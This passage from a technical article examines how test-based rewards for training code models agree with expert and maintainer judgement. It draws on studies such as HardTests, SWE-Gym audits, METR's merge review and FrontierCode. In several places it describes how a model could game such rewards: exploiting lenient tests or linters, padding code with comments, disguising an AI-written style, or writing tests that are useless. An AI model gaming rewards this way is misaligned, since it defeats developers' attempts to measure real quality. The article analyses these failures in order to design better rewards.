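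| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o | Human contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0 / 79.0 | 87.8 / 75.4 | 81.5 / 80.8 |
| CodeContests | 51.6 / 86.0 | 84.7 / 89.0 | 77.9 / 86.3 |
| HardTests, small inputs only | 42.4 / 92.3 | 80.9 / 97.7 | 62.7 / 94.2 |
| With random or balanced inputs added | 64.7 / 92.0 | 91.2 / 96.9 | 76.8 / 93.2 |
| With adversarial inputs added as well | 79.2 / 91.7 | 93.2 / 96.5 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

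The full HardTests set had 11.2 points higher precision and 11.0 points higher recall than the two older collections, TACO and the AlphaCode team's CodeContests, averaged over both collections and all four sources of programs. The exception was precision on human-written programs, where TACO's tests scored slightly higher.

Within HardTests (the last three rows), each addition raises precision but lowers recall, because every extra test is another chance to reject a correct program. Going from small inputs to the full set raises precision by 12 to 37 points and lowers recall by only 0.6 to 1.9 points.

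Adversarial inputs raised precision most for the weakest model, by 14.5 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but only 2.0 for GPT-4o. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers more often write programs that are correct but slow. Of the programs that failed in their data, 30.0% of those by models were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those by people.

Even the full set accepts many wrong programs on hard problems. In the hardest group, precision on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 17.8% with TACO's tests to 55.9% with HardTests, so 44% of the programs HardTests accepted were still wrong. Part of the reason, as with the AlphaCode figure for APPS, is that a weak model rarely writes a correct program for such problems.

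### Reinforcement learning with harder tests

He and colleagues then used GRPO with a full-suite reward to train Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They scored both trained models on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
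| Trained with HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

Training with HardTests produced the better model, but its gain over the starting model was only one problem out of 105 in pass@1, and about nine in pass@10. It is also unclear from this comparison whether the harder inputs caused the improvement. TACO's tests rejected about a fifth to a quarter of correct programs in the earlier measurements, so HardTests may have helped partly by accepting more correct programs.

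Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the partial-credit reward for faulty tests, found no benefit from HardTestGen. They rebuilt it and used it to train Qwen3-32B, which scored 65.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.8% when trained with tests that a model had written directly. Adversarial inputs may matter less for this larger model if it writes fewer slow programs, as GPT-4o's small gain in precision would suggest.

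The researchers' own method, RobustTests, uses real faulty programs instead of imagined ones. A model writes many programs for a problem, and the researchers keep those that pass some of the original tests and fail others. They show these programs to a model and ask for inputs that break at least one of them. They then group the tests by which faulty programs each one breaks, and pick from every group so that the final set covers many different faults.

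With the same 0-or-1 reward and about 40 tests per problem, RobustTests reached 67.8%. Leaving out either the new tests or the selection by group lowered the score by about a point, and leaving out both lowered it to 65.4%. This suggests that the variety of faults a set of tests can catch matters, not just the difficulty of each test. For the shared-elements problem, a model generating flawed programs might never produce the set fault, but a sample of real programs would probably contain it.

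*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a problem's original tests with training on those tests plus many generated ones. The experiments used about 1,000 contest problems and three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The added tests raised pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.2 points on new problems from the same collection, which the researchers scored with the same kind of generated tests. But on LiveCodeBench, all three models scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower when trained with the added tests than when trained on the original tests alone. The LiveCodeBench scores ignored time limits, so making a program faster did not raise its score.

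Harder tests are therefore less certain to help reinforcement learning on contest problems than to improve precision. Some runs gained several points, but others gained nothing outside the collection they trained on.

### Filtering training data with harder tests

Developers also use tests to decide which programs a model should imitate. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) studies this use with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a fixed set of examples, and not with reinforcement learning.

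They had the model DeepSeek-V3 write tests in three ways:

- For minimal tests, it saw only the problem.
- For structured tests, it also saw a candidate solution and the minimal tests, and had to cover edge cases and logic that those tests had missed.
- For contrastive tests, it saw several candidate solutions and had to write tests that at least one of them would fail.

The contrastive tests are adversarial in the sense used here. For each type of test, the researchers kept 70,000 programs that passed every test and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on those programs and other data. The average pass@1 over six benchmarks was three points higher with structured tests than with minimal tests, and contrastive tests added about one more point.

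Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised pass@1 by three points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed more of the hard problems. In a separate experiment, models trained on a harder mix of problems scored six points higher than those trained on an easier mix, even though programs had to pass only 60% of the tests.

Gureja and colleagues suspected that faulty tests were removing good programs, so they asked programmers to write better tests for 300 Python examples. Of the programs that had failed the minimal tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior programmers. Some of those programs may still be wrong, since the programmers' tests can miss faults too.

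These results only partly carry over to reinforcement learning. A developer can replace a correct program that a filter discards, but a reward that rejects a correct program usually makes the policy less likely to write such a program again.

### When harder tests are wrong

An invalid test has an input that breaks the problem's rules or a wrong expected output. In the RobustTests project, the validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but about 10% of the tests they accepted were still invalid.

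If each of a problem's 40 tests independently had a 10% chance of being invalid, only 1.5% of problems (0.9^40) would have no invalid test. If every invalid test also rejected correct programs, a correct program would almost never receive a full-suite reward. Training with a full-suite reward still worked well in that project, so the invalid tests were probably concentrated in some of the problems, or correct programs often passed them anyway.

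Chambon and colleagues added generated tests, before any cleaning, to 257 contest problems whose human submissions were already labelled correct or wrong. The average share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, but the share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. The difference between the two shares, the quantity J from *Rate or Fate?*, fell from 0.92 to 0.88. If the labels were right, the uncleaned tests were slightly worse overall than the originals.

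The labels were not always right, as the researchers found when they examined individual problems.

| Problem | Wrong programs accepted | "Correct" programs accepted | What inspection suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | The three rejected programs had bugs |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.67% | The new tests found real bugs |
| 77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | A hard problem with details the old tests missed |
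| 97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | An input broke the problem's rules |
| 67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | The inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time |

On Problem 77, the trade-off between catching wrong programs and rejecting correct ones is hard to judge. The new tests caught many wrong programs, but they also rejected 30 of the 154 programs labelled correct. Those 30 may all be correct, or most may have bugs that the original labels missed. Chambon and colleagues kept the problem because they thought removing such cases would leave only easy ones.

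Their filters mainly target tests like those for problems 67 and 97. They delete a generated test if more than 20% of the correct programs run out of time on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer. They limit how many tests they remove this way. They then drop a problem if its remaining tests still reject more than 25% of the correct programs or accept more than 5% of the wrong ones.

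### Hard problems and unstated demands

A test can have a low pass rate because the task is difficult or because the test checks for something the task never stated. A developer can't tell which from the pass rate alone, so rewarding programs for passing the hardest tests may reward guessing.

The same test can be fair under one task description and unfair under another. The shared-elements task requires ascending order, so the edge-case test correctly rejects the function with the set fault. If the task did not specify an order, the four programs that sort and the eight with the set fault would all be correct, but the edge-case test would still accept only four of the 16. The table shows how each test's results would correlate with the judgements of an expert who applies the task description correctly to every program.

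| Task description | Easy test | Edge-case test |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for ascending order | 0.33 | 1 |
| Does not mention order | 1 | 0.33 |

The edge-case test has a pass rate of 0.25 in both rows, and training would push the policy towards sorted output in each. This moves the policy towards programs the expert accepts in the first row, but in the second it penalises eight programs the expert would accept. A harder test brings the reward closer to expert judgement only if the expert, reading the same task, would also reject the programs the test rejects.

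Contest problems state which outputs are correct, so a valid hard test for them is usually fair. Task descriptions from real software projects are much less complete. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI explains that the tests for these tasks often come from a pull request (a proposed change to the project) and check that specific change. Programmers had discussed the change at length, but a model sees only the written task.

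OpenAI reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. A researcher then checked the flagged tasks with the help of AI agents, and five engineers independently examined each one. The AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The faults included over-strict tests, weak tests, and task descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements the tests enforced.

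The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks and failed only about 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the AI-assisted review classified as broken. Some of those 56 probably had tests that were too weak, and on others the model may have met a requirement that was not in the task description. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

### Unstated demands in training tasks

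Over-strict tests are common in training data too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from open-source projects. Each task gives the model an issue (a written report of a problem) and rewards a fix that passes hidden tests.

1. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read every check in the tests that the original code failed and the reference fix passed. They flagged a check if either thought it might reject a correct fix.
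2. For each flagged check, an AI agent wrote a different fix that followed the issue but departed from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
3. The agent ran the tests on this alternative. If they rejected it and the model considered it a reasonable reading of the issue, the task counted as having an over-strict test.
4. When the two models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's fixes and debated the case.

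The audit found over-strict tests in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. In about half of these tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the issue had not requested. Others required an exact piece of text, an interface that the issue did not specify or an arbitrary design choice. The audit did not count details that a programmer could infer from the project's existing code.

The share was much higher among tasks that looked hard. The researchers had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each of the 512 tasks in a training set eight times. Of the 77 tasks it never solved, 74% had tests that the audit had judged over-strict and that the researchers could not fix by adding to the issue, compared with 20% of the 435 tasks it solved at least once.

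One issue called for moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, to raise an error when someone removes a permission that does not exist. The tests also required a particular error message, which the issue did not state. Qwen3.5-9B failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence stating the message, the model succeeded in seven of eight.

An expert reading the original issue would have accepted an error with different wording. The test was hard only because the model didn't know which words to use. The average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 across 154 repaired tasks, but did not change on 92 unaltered tasks that the researchers remeasured.

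Two of the researchers reviewed a sample without seeing the audit's verdicts. Both judged that the task left the answer open for 33 of 45 flagged checks. These included all eight from tasks the model never solved but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved, so the audit may overstate how many of those sometimes-solved tasks have over-strict tests.

Sometimes it is hard to tell, even with care, whether a test goes beyond the issue. An issue for MONAI, a medical-imaging library, reported that a function mishandled arrays with no dimensions. The issue used a plain integer to show the cause, and the test also tried one. One AI model labelled this as going beyond the issue, while the other labelled it as within the issue on the grounds that a proper fix had to address the cause shown there.

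### What over-strict tests teach

With GRPO, the model learns almost nothing from a task it never solves, so over-strict tests affect training only when some programs pass them.

For example, one task, based on an issue in pandas, a data-analysis library, was to add a warning when someone uses an outdated form of input. The issue did not specify the wording, but the test required the exact text from the real project. All eight fixes in one group added a warning. Two used the project's sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded it differently.

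The average reward in that group was 0.25. This study's version of GRPO subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the two passing fixes had an advantage of +0.75 and the other four had −0.25. The update therefore favoured fixes that matched the project's wording over fixes that met the requirements in the issue. The model may have remembered the sentence from the pandas code, in which case it was rewarded for memory rather than programming skill.

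In another moto task, the issue was a request to change one function, but the tests required the same change to a second function that was not mentioned in the issue. Of 40 fixes written during training, 30 failed only the test for the second function. The only fix that earned a reward changed both functions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such errors affect the final model by training Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of several 512-task sets. The original and audited sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and similar average pass rates. In a third set, they replaced the original set's never-solved tasks with easier ones, as developers often do. The scores are average pass@1 on tasks from projects outside the training data.

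| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-Bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks instead of the original ones raised scores by 2.4 points on the first benchmark and 2.7 on the second. Removing the tasks that the model never solved did not have the same effect. It left in the over-strict tests that the model sometimes passed, and tasks with such tests supplied about a fifth of the groups with mixed rewards.

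The audited set mostly replaced bad tasks and contained only 42 repaired ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether repairing tasks is better than removing them. In addition, the model could learn to solve the audited set's never-solved tasks, which may account for part of the gain.

The last row of the table shows the opposite correction, adding tests. About a quarter of the passing fixes for the audited tasks were wrong, usually because they broke something that the tests did not cover. The researchers wrote 493 extra tests for 143 of the tasks to catch such fixes. They kept a test only if the reference fix passed it, as did every other passing fix that they had not classed as a false positive.

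These extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes in a sample from training, but benchmark scores did not change detectably. Training with the tests raised the rate at which the model passed them by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The gain in *Arctic-SWE* came from tasks whose original tests were all known to be too loose, while here the extra tests covered only 28% of the training set. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so the scores could not have shown whether the model had learned to write fewer wrong fixes.

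## What human reviewers judge that tests do not measure

Unit tests compare only outputs, so two programs that behave identically get the same reward even if a maintainer would accept one and ask for changes to the other.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a case from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. When a warning had several lines, the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the others directly to the error stream. The output is correct today, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go to the file. Under the task's criteria, this fault is enough to reject the change, but no test of the present output could detect it.

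### How often maintainers reject changes that pass

In a study published in March 2026, METR measured how often maintainers reject code changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Most of the changes had passed the tests. The oldest model dated from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

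The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, an instruction that favoured the models.

Maintainers do not always agree with their own projects' earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although on average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

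The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If T is the average test score and M the average merge rate before adjustment, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2,

which gives a T of about 58% and an M of about 23%. The adjustment raises the 23% to 33%. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected, so 100 typical changes divide up like this:

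| | Maintainer accepts | Maintainer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 23 | 35 |
| Fails the tests | 0 (assumed) | 42 |

Maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that passed, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. The assumption in the bottom row seems reasonable for these projects, because maintainers also looked at 31 failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found valid ones for only one task.

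The table implies a correlation of about 0.47 between the tests and the maintainers, by the formula used earlier for yes-or-no verdicts. Even an ideal automatic judge would fall short of 1, because the maintainers are inconsistent. If they accept 68% of mergeable changes and none of the others, as METR's adjustment implies, a judge that identified exactly the mergeable 33% would have a correlation of about 0.77 with their verdicts. Better tests and other checks could therefore raise the correlation from 0.47 to at most about 0.77.

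The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes and has a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that interval and 29 at the high end. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

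METR also counted a change as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so maintainers' fussiness over final details does not explain the gap.

### Which objections better tests could catch

Whether a better choice of tests would help depends on why maintainers rejected the changes, and the reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests and did not work as intended, which stronger tests could have caught. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, because changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected over code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on it than the Anthropic models. Many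 of the rejections for Opus 4 and GPT-5 would therefore have remained even with stronger tests.

The table sorts the common objections by what could detect them.

| Objection | Could a unit test catch it? | What else could? |
|---|---|---|
| Does not solve the problem, or has bugs | Yes, if a test covers the case | A careful reader |
| Breaks other code | Usually, by running the project's other tests | A careful reader |
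| Bad formatting or missing type labels | No | A linter, a program that checks code against style rules |
| Comes with weak tests of its own | Not directly | Running those tests on the unfixed code |
| Touches files it should not | Rarely | A limit on which files may change |
| Verbose, brittle or against the project's habits | No | A human or AI reviewer |

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection, so a change they rejected for a bug may also have been badly written, and fixing the bug might not have got it accepted. An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update*, recorded every problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the model's changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

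| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-rule or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only the first problem was clearly rarer among the four changes that passed. Four changes are too few to establish much, but they fit the idea that a test result carries little information about the other problems. The reviewers estimated that the four needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that human developers had spent on the tasks.

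Both studies gave the model a single attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. It expects better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. The March study also covered one benchmark and one agent set-up. Some maintainers may have recognised the human-written changes, since their own projects had merged them. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

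### Newer models and written criteria

Models have improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest thing to an update is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Over 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and turned their standards into criteria that a computer can check. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for the maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change earns a weighted share of the remaining points.

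Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) scores Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. They scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, so the average score cannot exceed the share of attempts that clear all the blockers. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared them in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

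These scores cannot show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the maintainers chose difficult tasks and no one reviewed each finished change as METR's maintainers did. Written criteria apply the same standard to every change, which removes a reviewer's inconsistency. However, they can miss a fault that the maintainer did not foresee but would have spotted when reading the code.

### Merge records as a substitute

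The thousands of merge decisions that open-source projects make in public depend on much besides code quality, which limits their use as expert judgement. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that most of the AI-written pull requests it studied, which maintainers had closed and marked as unwanted, received no comment or review. Some maintainers gave no reason except that the code looked AI-written, and others refused AI contributions on principle. A model trained on such decisions could raise its reward by disguising its style. METR mostly avoided this problem because its maintainers did not know who had written the code they reviewed.

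Acceptance by reviewers can be just as uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI agents' attempts to make software faster. Only one fix in nine included a speed test, and the study found no association between including one and getting merged. Past merge rates and track records helped predict merging more than any group of features describing the fix itself.

### Instruction following and human preference

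*SWE-IF*, from Google DeepMind and two universities, assesses code quality using instructions that a program can check. It starts from the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a popular Python linter, and arrives at 30 instructions about style, structure, documentation, error handling and libraries. One instruction limits the number of branches in a function. It could reject the forty-line version of the shared-elements problem with nested loops, even though that version would pass every unit test.

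They gave each of the 31 models two scores. The first was its pass@1 on ordinary programming problems, and the second was how often it obeyed one added instruction. They then compared a weighted mixture,

α × instruction following + (1 − α) × test score,

with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings rest on over 800,000 votes about code.

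On practical programming tasks, the mixture's Pearson correlation with the ratings was highest at α = 0.4, and its Spearman rank correlation was highest at α = 0.7. Instruction following alone had a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher than test scores alone on these tasks. On contest problems, test scores alone predicted the ratings better than instruction following alone.

A mixture with the best α can never do worse than either score alone, because α can be set to 0 or 1. The evidence for combining the scores is therefore the size of the improvement, which the researchers describe as clear, and the similarity of the best weights for both kinds of problem. The voters had not given the models these 30 instructions, so the second score probably reflects a broader trait, such as attention to what a user asks for.

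These correlations compare models, so they cannot be set beside the 0.59 and 0.49 that Wen and colleagues found for individual programs. Imagine three models that pass the tests on 40%, 50% and 60% of problems, and suppose people approve of 40%, 50% and 60% of their programs. Across the models, the correlation is 1. But suppose also that, within each model, people approve of failing programs as often as passing ones. Then the share of programs that both pass and win approval is 16%, 25% and 36%, or 25.7% on average, and the correlation across programs is

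(0.257 − 0.25) / 0.25 ≈ 0.03.

Test scores would rank these models perfectly but would be almost useless for predicting which program a person would like. A training reward has to compare programs that the same model wrote for the same problem, so ranking models well is weak evidence that test scores would make a good reward.

### Correctness against automatic measures of quality

Other researchers compare test results with quality metrics computed from the code's text, known as static metrics. Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, had four models solve 85 HumanEval exercises in C#. Across the 340 programs, the correlation between the share of tests passed and a combined quality score was 0.075. They conclude that correctness and quality are separate dimensions.

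The correlation supports a weaker conclusion. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.18, even if we treat the 340 programs as independent. The models were all from 2025 or earlier, and their programs passed 96% to 99% of the tests on average. Only 16 programs failed any. With so few failures, even a large difference in quality between correct and faulty programs would produce a low correlation. If the results were pass or fail, the same difference would give a correlation of around 0.18 in a sample where half the programs failed. The quality score is also hard to interpret because correctness is one of its five equally weighted parts.

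*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) studied 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models, and many of the programs failed their tests. Programs that passed were longer on average, but they scored better on a maintainability index and had fewer of the maintainability problems that one analysis tool checks for. Models that solved more problems also tended to write more complex code. This is partly because many failed programs are unfinished, and an unfinished program can look short and simple. On HumanEval, the more accurate models tended to write cleaner code, without the same increase in length. The relationship between correctness and quality therefore depends on the metric and the problems.

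Static metrics are proxies too, and their results can conflict. In correct programs written by Qwen3-235B-A22B, the average number of style and error warnings rose from 5.2 on easy problems to 13.9 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines of code fell from 45.7 to 33.8. Whether the code appears worse on hard problems therefore depends on whether the warning count is adjusted for length.

A model trained on the maintainability index could raise its reward by adding comments, whether or not they helped a reader, because comments increase the score. On the easy problems, correct programs from OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same average length and complexity, but o3's scored 82 and DeepSeek-R1's scored 65. The obvious difference is that o3 wrote 3.6 lines of comments per program and DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost none.

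Maintainers do not follow code-quality metrics closely when deciding what to merge. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) looked at AI-written changes meant to tidy up existing code. Projects merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a Python linter. A reward that penalised every new warning would have penalised many changes that maintainers accepted.

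### How an extra score changes the reward

A developer who wants to reward quality as well as correctness has to decide how to combine the scores. Under GRPO, even a small bonus for style can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 programs for the shared-elements problem are correct, but only 12 are neatly formatted. With tests alone, every program gets a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing. With a bonus of 0.1 for neatness, the mean reward is 1.075 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the neat programs get an advantage of +0.58 and the others get −1.73.

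Those are the same advantages that separated working programs from crashing ones in the first example of training. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same result as a larger one, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the bonus.

When all 16 programs are wrong, the arithmetic is identical, and the model learns to write neat programs that don't work. To prevent this, a developer can pay the bonus only to programs that pass the tests:

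R = R_tests × (1 + b × q),

where R_tests is the full-suite reward, q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and b is the size of the bonus. FrontierCode's blockers do the same job in its scoring. If four programs in a group are correct and two of those are neat, a bonus of 0.1 gives the neat ones an advantage of +1.84, the other correct ones +1.62 and the 12 wrong ones −0.58. Correctness now matters far more than neatness.

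The rule does not help when every program in a group passes, because the quality score alone then determines the advantages. Such groups become more common as the model improves, so the later stages of training may depend heavily on how good the quality score is if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. An algorithm that only subtracts the mean would keep the effect small, with advantages of +0.025 and −0.075 in the first example.

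### What can supply the extra score, and how it goes wrong

Linters need the fewest resources of any source. Their results are consistent and they require no reference solution, which is why *SWE-IF* suggests using its 30 checks as a training reward. But a model can learn to exploit consistent errors, as it can with lenient tests. It can leave out code that would trigger warnings if each warning lowers the reward, or pad its programs if the penalty is based on warnings per line.

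Asking a model to follow style rules can also make its code less correct. When *SWE-IF* added five instructions to each problem, average pass@1 fell by about 6% of its original value. On contest problems, o4 mini's score dropped from 81% to about 68% when it received the instructions one at a time. The models had been told to follow the rules but not trained to, so training might reduce these losses. It might also teach a model to give up some correctness for style if the reward for style were large enough.

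Lu and colleagues use several other checks for grading, and each could in principle be part of a reward. One check runs the model's tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail. This would catch a common weakness, since *Merged, Not Measured* found that the tests in merged performance fixes mostly passed on the unfixed code too. A model could still satisfy the check with a useless test, such as one that fails on the unfixed code only because it calls a function that did not yet exist there.

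Another check limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. This discourages unnecessary edits, but it would reject a good solution that needed to change a file the task's author had not thought of. A third check has a language model adapt the tests to the names and wording that a solution uses. This helps with over-strict tests, but the model may change a test so much that a wrong solution passes.

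FrontierCode uses an AI reviewer to score the readability and design of a change against a written criterion. Such a reviewer can object to the mixed use of `LOG_WARNING` and the error stream, which no linter rule is likely to cover. It can also make the same mistakes as hurried people. A reviewer that sees only the change, and not the rest of the project, would be like the reward model in Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, which judged arguments about a story it could not read. Developers can compare the AI reviewer's scores with human labels before training, but training may then lead the policy to write the kind of code that the reviewer overrates.

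Good criteria also take a long time to write. The FrontierCode maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, writing criteria for the 3,521 problems on which Li and colleagues trained their models would take about 141,000 hours, slightly more than rating every program from one of their training runs by hand. Developers would probably need criteria that apply to many tasks, but these would lose some of the project-specific knowledge that makes a maintainer's judgement valuable.

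There is little evidence from training. FrontierCode and *SWE-IF* used their checks to grade finished models. Ouyang and colleagues trained models with static checks, but those checks detected errors in the code rather than poor style. METR left open how well AI reviewers could replace test results as a reward for work that is hard to check automatically. A direct comparison would require training one model on tests alone and another on the same tests plus a quality score, then asking maintainers to review both models' changes without knowing which model wrote which.

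## How to validate a test-based reward against expert judgement

A developer can estimate how well a reward matches expert judgement by having experts rate a few hundred programs, which costs far less than having them supply the reward during training. The estimate can be misleading if the programs are unlike those the policy will write or if the experts disagree with each other.

### The procedure

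1. Decide whose judgement the reward should match, and write down the question. "Is this program correct?" and "Would you merge this change?" can get different answers from the same expert.
2. Set aside some problems from training and sample programs for them from several stages: the starting model, and checkpoints from short trial runs with each candidate reward.
3. Run every candidate reward on every program. Pick more of the programs on which the rewards disagree, and record how many programs of each kind there were, so that you can reweight the results.
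4. Have at least two experts rate each program independently. They shouldn't know the test results, which model wrote the program or what the other expert decided.
5. Mix in programs that you already know are good, as METR did with changes that the projects had merged years before. If the experts reject many of these, their verdicts on the other programs need the same allowance.
6. Compare all the candidate rewards with the same verdicts on the same programs.
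7. Train the model, then repeat the comparison with new programs from the trained policy.

The second and last steps are necessary because agreement depends on who wrote the programs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a theoretical paper, defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward on behaviour sampled from a base policy. This definition does not guarantee that the correlation will hold after training changes the policy. In the example with 100 invented programs, training on the simplest tests lowered the correlation between those tests and the expert's judgement from 0.53 to 0.29.

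In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) offer a partial model for sampling programs. They ran several kinds of automatic judge on the same set of programs, which GPT-4o had written for HumanEval and MBPP exercises. They asked it for both correct and deliberately faulty programs, then chose up to five per exercise with pass rates spread between 0 and 1. This sampling method guarantees a range of quality, but a program written to be wrong may have different faults from a policy's real attempts, so the policy's training checkpoints are a better source. The study also used existing tests as the standard of correctness, whereas validating a reward against expert judgement requires experts to assess the programs.

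To illustrate the third step, suppose a developer has 10,000 programs, the experts have time to judge 200, and the candidate rewards are the two simplest tests and the full suite.

| Group (invented numbers) | Programs | Reviewed | Experts accept | Estimated good programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the full suite | 2,000 | 80 | 72 | 1,800 |
| Pass only the simplest tests | 500 | 80 | 8 | 50 |
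| Fail the simplest tests | 7,500 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten programs from the middle group, the only group on which the two rewards differ. Reviewing 80 programs from that group overrepresents it. Experts accept 80 of the 160 reviewed programs that pass the simplest tests, or 50%. After reweighting to match the group's actual share, the estimate is 1,850 of 2,500, or 74%.

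The last row, which covers programs that both rewards reject, is also uncertain. Experts found no good programs among the 40 they reviewed, but the true rate could still be about 7%, or some 540 good programs. The full suite's recall, the share of good programs it accepts, would then be 75% rather than the 97% that the table suggests. Where over-strict tests are likely, as in tasks from real software projects, experts should review more of the programs that every reward rejects.

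### What each measure hides

Correlation is one way to summarise the comparison. Cohen's kappa is another. It measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of identical verdicts, and p_e is the share expected if each judge accepted the same number of programs but chose them at random. In the original mix of 100 invented programs, the simplest tests accept 50, the expert accepts 22, and the two give the same verdict on 72, so p_o is 0.72. By chance, p_e would be 0.50 × 0.22 + 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.44.

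| Compared with the expert (invented numbers) | Simplest tests | Full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Identical verdicts | 72% | 96% |
| Correlation | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 44% | 95% |
| Recall | 100% | 86% |

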